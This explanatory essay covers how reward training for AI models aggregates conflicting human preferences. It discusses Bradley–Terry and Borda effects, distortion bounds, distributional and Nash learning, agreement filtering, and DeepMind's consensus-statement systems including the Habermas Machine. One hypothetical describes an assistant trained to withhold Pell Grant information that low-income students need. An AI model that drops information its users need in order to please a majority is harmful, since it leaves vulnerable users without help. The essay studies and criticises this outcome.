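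In October, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) published another repair in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*. Their method adds a separate correction to each reply's linear score and looks for the smallest corrections that satisfy every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as cycles allow. A new reply has no correction, so a second version also penalises mistakes made by the linear part alone. They tested the linear part on data from the Habermas Machine, a system that helps groups find common ground. In each of 500 cases, five people had ranked four statements written by a language model.

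| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry model | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Nasipuri and colleagues' second version | 0.44% | 1.72% |

The groups are the same size as the team of colleagues, so the reversed unanimous preferences suggest that the problem can arise in practice. The comparison is less fair for majority preferences, because the new method aims to match majorities, while Bradley–Terry training tends towards the Borda ranking, which sometimes overrules them. Nasipuri and colleagues also counted errors on the same preferences they had used for fitting, so the figures don't show how well either model would judge new statements.

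### What comparisons leave out

The release plans rank A, B, C by average rating, and majority votes between each pair give the same order. Bradley–Terry training still ranks B first. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that such cases exist.

They also identified a condition under which the fitted ranking matches the average. Each person's opinion of a reply may differ from the average, but the differences must be random and follow the same pattern for every reply. This is plausible when raters agree on what they want and make occasional mistakes. The release plans don't meet the condition, because ratings of A split into 7s and 2s while ratings of B stay between 4 and 6.

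Siththaranjan and colleagues simulated how standard reward training scores divisive options. They gave each option a number between 0 and 1. Everyone valued an option below 0.8 at its number. If the number was 0.8 or higher, half the people valued the option at twice its number and the other half at zero, so its average value was still its number. An option at 0.9 has a higher average value than one at 0.75, but its Borda score is only about 0.50, compared with 0.85 for the other option. The learned scores closely followed the Borda scores.

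In another example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, an assistant helps school students apply to college and asks whether they like seeing information about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from high-income families and would rather see something else. Training therefore teaches the assistant to leave out the information, which helps the majority slightly and badly hurts the students who need the money. Siththaranjan and colleagues also caution that giving extra weight to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

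They also used real data to test what happens when conflicting judgments are pooled. In a public dataset from Anthropic, annotators had judged half the pairs of replies on which was more helpful and half on which was less harmful. The team trained reward models on each half and on both together, without marking in the combined data which standard applied to each pair. They then measured how often each model scored a harmful reply above a safe one on prompts designed to get around safety rules.

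| Training data | Harmful reply preferred | Accuracy at picking the more helpful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model kept most of the helpfulness but lost much of the safety. Something similar could happen if participant 1 judged replies by speed, participant 4 judged them by risk, and the trainer recorded only which reply each preferred.

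No method of fitting the same data can fully solve this. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that any method that learns only from pooled comparisons will rank options wrongly by average preference for some population, even with unlimited data. The earlier example helps show why. When participants 1, 2 and 3 raise B from 4 to 6, all fifteen comparisons stay the same, but the plan with the highest average changes from A to B.

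People choose more consistently when they care more, so inconsistent choices contain some information about the strength of a preference. If one person compared the same two replies many times, the Bradley–Terry formula could use how often they changed their mind to recover the gap in how much they value the replies. Pooling different people's choices loses much of this information, because a 50–50 result could mean that everyone is indifferent or that two equal camps disagree strongly.

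Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to tell such populations apart, under certain assumptions about the structure of preferences. The trainer must know which comparisons came from the same person. Response times may also help, since they can show how strongly someone prefers a reply.

### How much average satisfaction can be lost

Gölz and colleagues measured how much average utility a method can lose by its distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that people could end up with half the average utility that was possible.

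They assume that each person gives every reply a value between 0 and 1 and chooses between replies according to a personal Bradley–Terry model. The probability that a person prefers one reply to another is 1 / (1 + e^(−η × gap)), where gap is the first reply's value to that person minus the second's, and η (eta) sets how consistently choices follow those values.

With η at 5, suppose about 20% of users value reply X at 1 and reply Y at 0, while the other 80% value Y at 0.1 and X at 0. The first group almost always chooses X. The second group chooses Y only about 62% of the time because the difference matters little to them. The comparisons therefore split about evenly between X and Y. Yet X has an average value of 0.20 and Y only 0.08, so a trainer who picks Y reduces the average value by a factor of about 2.5.

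Gölz and colleagues used a minority of this kind to prove a limit on every possible rule. If each user gives one comparison and there are many replies to choose from, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

They also proved that the Borda rule's distortion is never more than the square of this number. The same limit applies to standard reward training when nothing keeps the assistant close to its starting version.

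| η | How often a person picks a reply worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any rule can guarantee | Ceiling for the Borda rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | Over 99.99% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The loss can grow as people become more consistent, because a person who always picks their favourite doesn't show how much they prefer it. Borda's true worst case lies between the last two columns. Nash learning, which trains on the comparisons without first turning them into scores, achieves the lower figure.

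These limits describe what happens as the number of users goes to infinity, and they don't bound the loss for five people whose choices always match their rankings. Participants 1, 2 and 3 might value A at 1 and B at almost nothing, while participants 4 and 5 hardly care about any of the plans. Their rankings would be the same as before, B would still win, and nearly all the possible benefit would be lost. With the ratings they actually gave, the loss is small. On a scale from 0 to 1, A averages 0.67 and B 0.60, a ratio of 1.11.

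In practice, training keeps the assistant close to its starting version, and Gölz and colleagues found that this can make the results far worse. Suppose η is 5 and users value three replies as follows.

| | Reply X | Reply Y | Reply Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97.5% of users | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2.5% of users | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average value | 0.195 | 0.025 | 0.975 |

Z is by far the best of the three options. X beats it in 3.0% of comparisons and Y in 3.1%. Y's rate is slightly higher because a small minority strongly prefers Y. When X and Y are compared directly, 71% choose X. But if Z appears in the data 500 times as often as either X or Y, the comparisons with Z determine the scores, and Y scores higher than X.

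This does little harm if the assistant can learn to write Z. But if its starting version almost never writes Z and training must keep it close to that version, the choice is effectively between X and Y. Training then favours Y, which is worth about an eighth as much as X on average. Gölz and colleagues proved that such losses can grow exponentially with η. If the two replies in a pair are not drawn independently, the losses may have no limit.

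### The case for standard training

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (including Haghtalab, who also worked on the earlier paper) argue in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that this exponential loss is not a basic property of RLHF. They attribute it to a mismatch between the replies people compared and the replies the starting model writes. In the example with X, Y and Z, people mostly judged a reply that the model hardly ever produces.

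*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* analyses a version of RLHF that limits how extreme the scores can be. In a typical case, the distortion grows roughly in proportion to η times the logarithm of the largest mismatch, so even a large mismatch does only moderate harm. If people compared a reply 100 times as often as the starting model writes it, the logarithm would be 4.6, and at 1,000 times it would be 6.9. With no mismatch, RLHF matches the best possible guarantee up to a constant factor. The paper concludes that RLHF "does not usually break down simply because users have diverse preferences".

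This is a strong answer to the exponential result, and developers can act on it by collecting comparisons on replies from the model they are about to train. Feedback from a live conversation starts out well matched because participants judge the current model's replies. The match weakens if the developer reuses old feedback to train a later model.

The defence concerns average utility across a large population and doesn't guarantee good results for any particular team or minority. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) makes the same point about Nash learning, whose guarantee for the whole population doesn't extend to subgroups. A model could satisfy the average user while regularly giving the wrong advice to cautious teams like participant 4's. Matching the data also doesn't remove the effect of near-copies. If the starting model writes many versions of plan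 A, well-matched data will contain many of them too.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF performs so well in practice if it violates nearly every basic principle of voting theory. According to the summary of their result in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), part of the answer is that RLHF follows majority preferences when only one person labels each comparison. If a majority prefers one reply to each of the others, RLHF then ranks that reply first. This condition is realistic because developers often collect only one label per pair.

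When each pair gets only one label, however, the "majority" is whoever happened to label it. Suppose a randomly chosen colleague judges each pair of release plans. There is a 36% chance that A wins both its comparisons, a 40% chance that B wins both of its own, and a 24% chance that each plan wins once and all three tie. The scores follow the recorded labels every time, but A comes first in only 36% of cases, even though a majority of the team prefers it to each alternative.

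This luck would average out if the reward model were trained on thousands of similar conversations. But the data would then also include 60–40 splits between plans like A and B and unanimous preferences between plans like B and C, and under those conditions the Borda result holds again.

Standard training is easiest to defend when people mostly agree. Halpern et al. note that these methods have worked well on tasks where evaluators largely agree. If all five colleagues ranked the plans in the same order, the mean, the majority and the Borda count would all choose the same plan, and a trainer with free scores would lose nothing by letting the software choose the rule.

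## Training methods that do not reduce disagreement to one score

Trainers can keep more of people's feedback if they don't want the software to settle disagreements by default. Some methods predict a range of scores for each reply, some compare replies in pairs without scoring them, and some ignore replies that people judge in opposite ways. These methods would not all produce the same plan for the five colleagues, and they need different amounts of feedback from each person.

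### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues followed their Borda theorem with distributional preference learning, which predicts a distribution of scores for each reply. A reply that everyone finds acceptable should get a narrow distribution, and one that some people love and others hate should get a wide one. The spread represents disagreement or other unrecorded influences on the judgments, so more data won't necessarily narrow it.

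The method has two variants. The mean-and-variance variant predicts an average μ and a standard deviation σ for each reply and assumes a bell curve. The chance that reply a beats reply b is then

Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The categorical variant uses a fixed list of evenly spaced scores and predicts a probability for each, so it can represent two camps with nobody in between. The developer fits either variant in the same way as an ordinary reward model.

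The mean-and-variance variant can match all three results from the five colleagues' fifteen comparisons almost exactly, which Bradley–Terry scores can't. To do so, it has to give A a spread much wider than the gap between B and C. A then beats each of them about 60% of the time, while B and C have such narrow spreads that B nearly always beats C. A's average is about a quarter of a standard deviation above B's. The model therefore ranks A first on average, and A's wide spread shows that it is the plan people disagree about.

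A cautious trainer can act on that mark by subtracting k times the standard deviation from each average. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) call this risk-adjusted welfare in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*. The table applies it to the actual ratings.

| | Average | Standard deviation | Average minus half the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 5.00 | 2.45 | 3.78 |
| Plan B | 4.60 | 0.80 | 4.20 |
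| Plan C | 2.20 | 1.47 | 1.47 |

B overtakes A once k passes 0.24, so even slight caution changes the plan. But an unusually high rating can also increase the standard deviation, and with it the penalty. With k at 1, if participant 5 raised B's rating from 6 to 7, B's score would fall from 3.80 to 3.63, even though no one had lowered their rating. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a different cautious rule, which scores each reply by the 1st percentile of its distribution. Applied directly to five ratings, this is the same as the minimum rule, so B wins.

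They tested the method on the dataset in which annotators had judged half the pairs on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. To detect this mixture, they calculated r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the replies' average scores. The rest comes from the spread of scores within each reply.

| Training data | r², mean-and-variance | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
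| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both variants gave the mixed data the lowest value. But no fixed threshold would work, because 0.53 indicates mixed data in one variant and a single standard in the other. The same formula gives 0.34 for the five colleagues' ratings.

The team then measured how often each reward model trained on the mixed data preferred a harmful reply to a safe one.

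| Reward model | Harmful reply preferred | Accuracy at picking the more helpful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, by average | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, by average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from the cautious rule. When replies were ranked by average, both variants that predict a spread did worse than the standard model. For example, one prompt asked for an encyclopedia article on tools for cutting down a stop sign. The mean-and-variance model gave the harmful reply a higher average but also a wider spread, so the safe reply ranked higher under the cautious rule. The best result was still well above the 3.7% for the model trained on harmlessness alone, and the test covered only how reward models score existing replies.

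A learned spread is better treated as a warning of disagreement than as a measurement of it. To predict a comparison, the method draws a score for each reply independently, as if a different person had judged each one. Applied to the colleagues' true ratings, this predicts that A beats C 84% of the time and B beats C 88% of the time, when the real figures are 60% and 100%. Training would therefore find exaggerated spreads, because they fit the comparisons better than the true ones. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves more generally that, without information about who judged what, no method that fits a model by minimising an average loss can reliably recover how much people differ in the strength of their preference between two replies, however much data it has.

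Later work has often used several reward models instead of one wide distribution. Some methods sort annotators into groups and train a model for each, and others adapt a shared model to each person. Halpern and colleagues describe a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the shares in the pooled data. For the release plans, the only mixture of strict rankings that does this puts 60% weight on A, B, C and 40% on B, C, A. The trainer would recover both camps without knowing who belongs to which. But the five colleagues still need one plan, and drawing a reward model at random according to these weights would give them A 60% of the time and B 40%.

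### Keeping the pairwise majorities

Another approach keeps the result of every head-to-head vote instead of converting the results into scores. The margin of one reply over another is the share of people who prefer the first minus the share who prefer the second. A maximal lottery, which Germain Kreweras proposed in 1965, assigns probabilities to the replies so that its average margin against every reply, and therefore against every other lottery, is at least zero.

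Suppose three people rank three plans as A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 2 to 1, a margin of 1/3 of the votes. Let a, b and c be the probabilities of plans A, B and C.

- Against A, the lottery's average margin is (c − b)/3, so c must be at least b.
- Against B, it is (a − c)/3, so a must be at least c.
- Against C, it is (b − a)/3, so b must be at least a.

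All three can hold only if the probabilities are equal, so each plan gets 1/3.

When the majorities differ in size, the options get unequal probabilities. In the earlier seven-person cycle, A and C get 3/7 each and B gets 1/7, whereas the Schulze method ranked C last.

The five colleagues' majority preferences contain no cycle, and A beats both B and C by a margin of 0.2. Any lottery that gave B or C some probability would have a negative average margin against A, so A gets all the probability. Halpern and colleagues note that a strict Condorcet winner always does. How often each pair appears in the data doesn't affect this result, provided the trainer knows the shares. Adding many C drafts could change the Bradley–Terry winner from A to B, but A would still get all the probability in this method.

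Nash learning from human feedback applies the same idea to a language model. It uses a model that predicts which of two replies people would prefer. The goal is an assistant whose replies are preferred at least half the time over those of any other assistant. In practice, the assistant trains against versions of itself. As in ordinary RLHF, a penalty keeps it close to its starting version.

That penalty can change the plan. Suppose the starting version writes A, B and C equally often. With the preference shares from the example and the penalised objective that Halpern and colleagues give, training settles at these probabilities:

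| Weight on the penalty | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 37% | 27% |
| 0.1 | 64% | 31% | 5% |
| 0.01 | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

Under a heavy penalty the assistant keeps writing C, so how well a plan does against C still matters, and B does best against it. B remains the most likely plan until the penalty weight falls below about 0.43. C's share then drops below a fifth, the same threshold that determined the choice between A and B in Bradley–Terry training.

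When each person gives one comparison, no rule can guarantee lower distortion than Nash learning. Gölz and colleagues prove Nash learning's guarantee in a few steps, where η again measures how consistently people choose.

1. The assistant wins at least half its comparisons against any allowed rival, including the one with the highest average utility.
2. For one person, let u be the value of the assistant's reply and v the value of the rival's. The chance that the person prefers the assistant's reply, minus 1/2, is never more than η(u/4 − ℓv). Here ℓ is the chance of picking a reply worth 1 over one worth 0, minus 1/2, divided by η.
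3. Averaging over people and replies shows that a quarter of the assistant's average utility is at least ℓ times the rival's. The rival's average is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ) times the assistant's.

With η at 5, ℓ is about 0.099, so people get at least 39% of the best achievable average. The proof holds for any starting version and any limit on how far training may move from it, as long as the version used for comparison stays within the same limit. But the proof covers only the average, and all the probability goes to A whether three of five people prefer it or all five do.

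In a cycle, the difficulty is instead that the assistant has to defend a random choice to the people who must live with it. If the draw gives the three-person group plan A, two of them would rather have had C, and the assistant can only explain that C wasn't drawn. Asking again may also produce a different plan, so someone who wants C could keep regenerating the reply and would have a 70% chance of seeing it within three tries.

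The best defence of the lottery is that any fixed choice would be arbitrary too. The three people's positions are symmetrical, so a rule that always picked A would favour one of them for no reason. People accept coin tosses in such cases, but usually because they can see the tie and agree to the toss beforehand. An assistant that explained the cycle and let the group decide, or drew lots once in front of everyone, would be easier to defend than one that silently picked a plan at random.

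### Learning only from agreement

A trainer can also avoid taking sides by using only the replies on which the separate rewards agree. *GD2PO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method of this kind for rewards that measure different objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Those rewards don't represent people, so applying the method to the five colleagues would extend it beyond its original purpose.

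*GD2PO* filters out replies on which the rewards conflict before it updates the assistant. The assistant writes several replies to each prompt. For each reward, the method subtracts the average over those replies and divides by the standard deviation, so a positive result means the reply scored above average on that reward. Ordinary training would then add up each reply's results, and positive and negative results could cancel out. GD2PO's hard filter drops any reply that has both. Its soft filter divides the absolute value of the sum by the sum of the absolute values, and drops the reply if this ratio is too low. The method then scales down the whole update for each prompt according to the fraction of replies it kept.

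Treating each colleague as a reward gives these numbers:

| | Participants 1, 2 and 3 (each) | Participant 4 | Participant 5 | Total | Share that survives cancelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | +1.22 | −1.34 | −1.22 | +1.11 | 18% |
| Plan B | 0 | +1.07 | +1.22 | +2.29 | 100% |
| Plan C | −1.22 | +0.27 | 0 | −3.41 | 86% |

The hard filter keeps only B. It drops C because participant 4 likes C slightly better than their own average. The assistant learns to write B more often, at a third of the normal strength. The soft filter, with a threshold of 80%, keeps B and C, so the assistant learns to write B more often and C less often. Both filters drop A, the plan the group is arguing over, so the assistant learns nothing about it. B would have had the highest total even without filtering, so the main effect of the filters is that the assistant is no longer trained to write A more often.

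The reported gains are modest. On a test of whether models call the right software tool, the hard filter beat the best competing method by 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points on three models, but each gain was smaller than the standard deviation across the filter's five runs. On helpfulness and harmlessness, the average score rose from 5.60 to 5.70 for one model and from 5.76 to 5.81 for another, but the reward models that gave these scores had also supplied the training signal. With three rewards for tool calling, the smallest model got 54.5% correct with the hard filter, 55.3% with no filter and 56.0% with the soft filter. Liu and colleagues suggest that sign conflicts become too crude a test as the number of rewards grows.

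That problem would be worse with people. If each participant independently has an 80% chance of liking a reply, a group of five will agree unanimously about it 33% of the time, and a group of twenty about 1% of the time. The assistant would learn almost nothing from large groups, and a single contrary participant could block any lesson.

Discarding disputed replies also favors the assistant's existing habits. If it starts out recommending a full Friday release in most conversations and teams disagree about that, it will keep recommending it. Some objections should outweigh the other participants' agreement. Suppose four colleagues like a plan that mentions participant 5's medical appointment, but participant 5 objects. The hard filter discards the reply, when the assistant should have learned to leave such details out.

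For a model that everyone uses, there is still a good case for some filtering, because it keeps one team's 3–2 split from shaping the advice other teams get. It would be safer to apply the filter only to matters of taste and handle factual corrections and privacy complaints separately.

### What a second answer from the same person reveals

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show which extra questions can reveal what lies behind an anonymous 50–50 split.

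| Behind the 50–50 split | Two different people disagree | One person, asked twice, gives different answers | Chooses "no preference" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses inconsistently | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two equal camps have firm views | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

If each person makes one forced choice, a trainer can fill in only the first column of figures, which is the same in all three rows. Asking the same person again identifies the firm camps, and offering "no preference" identifies indifference. A trainer needs both to distinguish all three cases. Saravanan and colleagues measure lasting disagreement as twice the difference between the first two columns. For the five colleagues choosing between A and B, two randomly drawn answers from the group differ 48% of the time. If each person's view is firm, they always give the same answer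 when asked again, so the measure is 2 × (0.48 − 0) = 0.96, close to its maximum of 1.

They recommend averaging out inconsistency, personalising replies when groups have firm opposing preferences, and asking more questions when many people have no preference. Everyone in a shared conversation gets the same reply, so personalising can't settle disputes between such groups, and those disputes need an explicit aggregation rule. The calculation also assumes that a person's two answers are linked only by that person's underlying view. A colleague who sees the same two plans twice in one afternoon will probably remember the first answer and repeat it, which would make a hesitant choice look firm.

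Asking each person about two different pairs avoids that problem. Suppose one population consists half of people who want fast releases and half of people who want slow ones. In another population nobody cares about speed, but half want detailed plans and half want brief ones. The trainer asks about these two pairs:

- a fast, detailed plan against a slow, brief one
- a fast, brief plan against a slow, detailed one

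Both populations split 50–50 on both questions, but in the first, each person picks the fast plan both times or the slow plan both times. In the second, everyone picks the fast plan once and the slow plan once. A trainer who knows which answers came from the same person can tell which population is divided over speed.

Ge and colleagues prove in their 2026 paper that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the entire distribution of preferences in a large population. One comparison per person reveals the average preference but not the spread, which rules like risk-adjusted welfare depend on. The proof assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of the reply, that everyone's weights have the same overall size, and that the trainer can find pairs of replies that differ in any chosen combination of features. Without such assumptions, even the average estimated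 from pooled comparisons can be wrong, as in the earlier impossibility result.

Ge and colleagues show that single comparisons can also recover the whole distribution if they record whether a person strongly prefers one reply, for almost any fixed definition of "strongly". This requires somewhat more control over the pairs, because the size of the difference between the replies now matters as well. A product could offer "much better" and "slightly better" buttons, which would be less tedious than a second question.

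Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, drop the assumption about features and ask how many repeated comparisons a trainer needs to rank options by average utility. They assume that each person chooses by a Bradley–Terry model with a known consistency. The obvious method estimates how much more each person values one option than the other, keeps the estimate within the possible range and averages over people. The estimates are biased downward for people whose true difference is at the top of the range, because they can be too low but never too high, and adding more people doesn't remove this error.

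Let Δ be the smallest difference in average utility that the ranking must get right. The obvious method needs a number of repeats per person that grows at least as fast as 1/Δ², so making Δ ten times smaller requires about a hundred times as many repeats. Aiyer and Shao correct the bias and reduce the growth to log(1/Δ), which they prove is the best possible. With their correction, making Δ ten times smaller adds only a fixed number of repeats. One version of their method varies the number of repeats at random and needs only a constant number on average, however small Δ is.

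A public website may not be able to collect even a few repeat votes from each person. Aiyer and Shao's methods need several votes from one person on the same pair and task. In the January 2024 Chatbot Arena dataset they cite, 90,000 users cast 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each. A group of five can more easily give ratings instead. Participant 1 can rate the plans 7, 4 and 1 in a few seconds, and if the trainer keeps the ratings linked to the person, no one has to answer the same question twice.

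## Reward models that predict group agreement

The five colleagues have been choosing among three plans. A language model could write dozens more in a minute, and one of them might suit everybody, but nobody wants to rate them all. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, have built two systems that predict each person's ratings instead. Both systems keep each person's predicted ratings separate until the last step, so the developer has to choose how to combine them.

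### From written opinions to a chosen text

The two systems share the same basic steps:

1. Each participant writes a short opinion.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes several candidate texts.
3. A second model takes one participant's opinion and one candidate, and predicts how much that participant will agree with the candidate. It repeats this for every participant and every candidate.
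4. An aggregation rule combines the predictions and picks a winner.
5. The participants read the winner and judge it for themselves.

The model in step 3 is a personalised reward model. Its score depends on o, the participant's own opinion, as well as on the question and the text. It still uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but the score gap between texts y and y′ is now

d = r(question, o, y) − r(question, o, y′)

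Opposite judgments therefore no longer cancel out. When two people disagree about which of two replies is better, ordinary training can't get the total loss below 1.39. A personalised reward model can score y higher by 1 for one person and y′ higher by 1 for the other, which lowers the total loss to 0.63. Larger gaps would lower it further.

The model can make predictions for people who supplied no training data, because its only information about a person is what they have written. But if participant 4 writes only "not keen on Friday", the model has little information to base a prediction on.

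Suppose the candidates include plan D, a Friday release with an automatic rollback and a hired support team for the weekend. The model predicts a 6 from each of participants 1 to 4 and a 7 from participant 5. D's mean is 6.2, against 5.0 for plan A. D was not on the original list, so no aggregation rule could have picked it. The writing step can therefore matter as much as the voting step.

Personalised reward models can also use a person's rating history or an interview with them. De, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *Supernotes*, predict how users of the social network X will rate fact-checking notes. They describe each rater by two numbers calculated from past ratings, which represent how readily the person calls notes helpful and their viewpoint. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, a language model interviews a person about examples, and a second model uses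 the interview to judge new cases. In studies with 30 participants, this method was 9 to 12% more accurate than a version without the reflective interview.

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) shows that the error of a personalised reward model depends on the number of raters as well as the number of examples. Ten thousand ratings from the five colleagues could train a model to predict those five people's preferences well, but would be a poor basis for predicting a sixth person's.

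### Bakker and colleagues' consensus statements

Bakker and colleagues built the earlier system in 2022. They recruited 3,211 people in the UK, in 746 groups of four or five, and asked them questions such as whether to lower speed limits. Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, wrote statements intended to win the whole group's agreement.

Participants rated each statement from 1 to 7, once for agreement and once for quality. In training, each participant rated six statements, which gave up to 15 pairs. The team removed ties and the ratings of people who were inconsistent when they rated the same statement twice. They then trained the personalised reward model to predict which statement in each pair the rater preferred. Removing inconsistent raters makes the data cleaner but may exclude people who were undecided.

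The team used the quality ratings to select statements for fine-tuning the writing model. They kept statements with an average quality of 6 or more, whether or not people agreed with them, so that the candidates would still cover a range of positions. In the finished system, the writing model produced 16 candidates and the system showed the one with the highest average predicted agreement. Choosing by other welfare functions made no reliable difference to people's ratings.

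| The system's statements compared with | How often the system's statements scored higher for agreement |
|---|---|
| Statements from Chinchilla without fine-tuning | Over 70% |
| Other members' opinions, on average | 78% |
| The other member's opinion that the participant liked best | 65% |

The comparison in the last row also used the system's best-liked statement. That figure was 59.5% on topics absent from the training data. The human opinions were fairly easy to beat because their writers weren't trying to win over the group.

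Fine-tuning the writing model accounted for more of the improvement than predicting agreement did. The team tested a version that used the same fine-tuned model but wrote only one statement and made no predictions. People agreed more with the full system's statements, but this effect (a coefficient of 0.12) was less than a third of the effect of fine-tuning (0.40).

In about half the rounds, participants started out on different sides of the question. In 40.8% of these divisive rounds, everyone rated a statement from the system "somewhat agree" or higher, though they may not have settled the original question.

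The team also tested whether the statements reflected the particular group or were just generally agreeable. They left one or two members' opinions out of the input without telling anyone. Those members' agreement ratings were 0.47 points lower on the seven-point scale, but their quality ratings were not reliably lower. The statements were therefore partly tailored to the group, but the drop in agreement was modest, so much of their appeal was probably general.

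### The Habermas Machine

The later system is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) describes the system and reports experiments with 5,734 participants, all in the UK.

Participants, usually in groups of five, first had five minutes to write an opinion. A fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla wrote 16 candidate statements, and a 1.4-billion-parameter Chinchilla predicted how each participant would rank them. The system used the predicted rankings as ballots in a simulated election, combined them by the Schulze method, and kept the winning statement.

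The system did this several times to produce a shortlist, usually of four statements, for the participants to rank. A second Schulze election used the participants' real rankings to choose the group's statement. With four shortlisting elections and five participants, the system used 320 predictions to narrow 64 candidates to the four statements that people read.

In the critique round that followed, each participant privately wrote what they thought of the winning statement. The writing model used these critiques, the original opinions and the winning statement to write new candidates for another round of simulated and real elections. Finally, participants chose between the first winner and the revised one.

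| Experiment | Participants | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine against human mediators | 439 | Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time |
| Revised against initial statements, three experiments | 1,692 | Participants preferred the revised statement 64 to 68% of the time |
| Revision with and without the critiques | 245 | Groups ranked statements that used the critiques higher |
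| Reading and rating each other's opinions, no mediator | 372 | No change in group agreement |
| Virtual citizens' assembly | 200 | Group agreement rose, as in the main experiments |

The third experiment tested whether people preferred revised statements simply because they had put more work into them. Everyone wrote critiques, but the system ignored some of them. People preferred the statements that used the critiques, which shows that the critiques' content helped.

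The human mediators were not professionals, which is a fair criticism. The team picked one member at random from each of 75 six-person groups, told them how to write a group statement, and paid them a bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say the machine's main advantage is its speed and potential scale, not superhuman skill. The 56–44 result against instructed amateurs supports that modest claim, but it doesn't show how the machine would do against an experienced mediator who can question people and return with several drafts.

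The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and longer statements tended to get higher ratings. Participants still agreed more with the machine's statements after the team allowed for length. Raters from outside the groups found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority view.

#### How opinions changed

The team measured group agreement as the percentage of people on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other. A 3–2 split scores 20 points and a 4–1 split scores 60. Across the three main experiments, agreement rose by an average of about eight points. One person joining the majority in a 3–2 group adds 40 points, so the average rise equals one such switch in every five discussions. In the first experiment, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

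Participants' own reports also suggest modest changes. They said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30.1% of rounds and had not changed in 60.3%. The majority side gained members in 29 to 32% of the initially divided rounds, and the minority side in 20 to 26%.

Reading and rating other people's opinions had no such effect, so the group statement seems to have contributed to the convergence. In an exploratory analysis, opinions also converged in rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so a good summary from any mediator may be enough.

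The team ran the citizens' assembly to replicate its results with a more representative sample. Participants met online for three one-hour sessions and discussed the same nine questions, and the team found some evidence of a shared shift on five of them. Support for trying to reduce the prison population, for example, rose from 60% to 75%. The team found no evidence that a slant in the machine's statements had caused the shifts, but a test on nine questions could have missed a small effect.

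#### How much weight minorities got

To measure whose views ended up in a statement, the team used embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. They used these numbers to place each opinion and statement on a line from disagreement to agreement. They then calculated how much weight minority opinions would need for a weighted average of the opinions to match the statement's position.

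People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements, equal to their share, and 0.36 after the critiques. The weight probably rose because the first winning statement suited the majority, so the minority had more to criticise.

This is evidence against the claim that the machine ignores dissenters, but the measure is rough. An opinion's position on the line correlated at 0.64 with the writer's rating of the question. A statement can also lie closer to the minority's position without giving the minority what it most wants. The weights are averages, so participants 4 and 5 may not get the same weight in their own conversation.

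### Older models and later systems

Both systems used Chinchilla, a model from 2022. Tessler and colleagues found that their small, specialised reward model did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that they prompted but did not fine-tune. At that time, training on people's actual rankings helped more than size. Gemini 1.5 Pro is now far behind the best models, so neither this comparison nor the machine's 56% shows what a current system could do.

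The later studies test variants of the design or different kinds of mediation, and none repeats the original experiment with new human groups.

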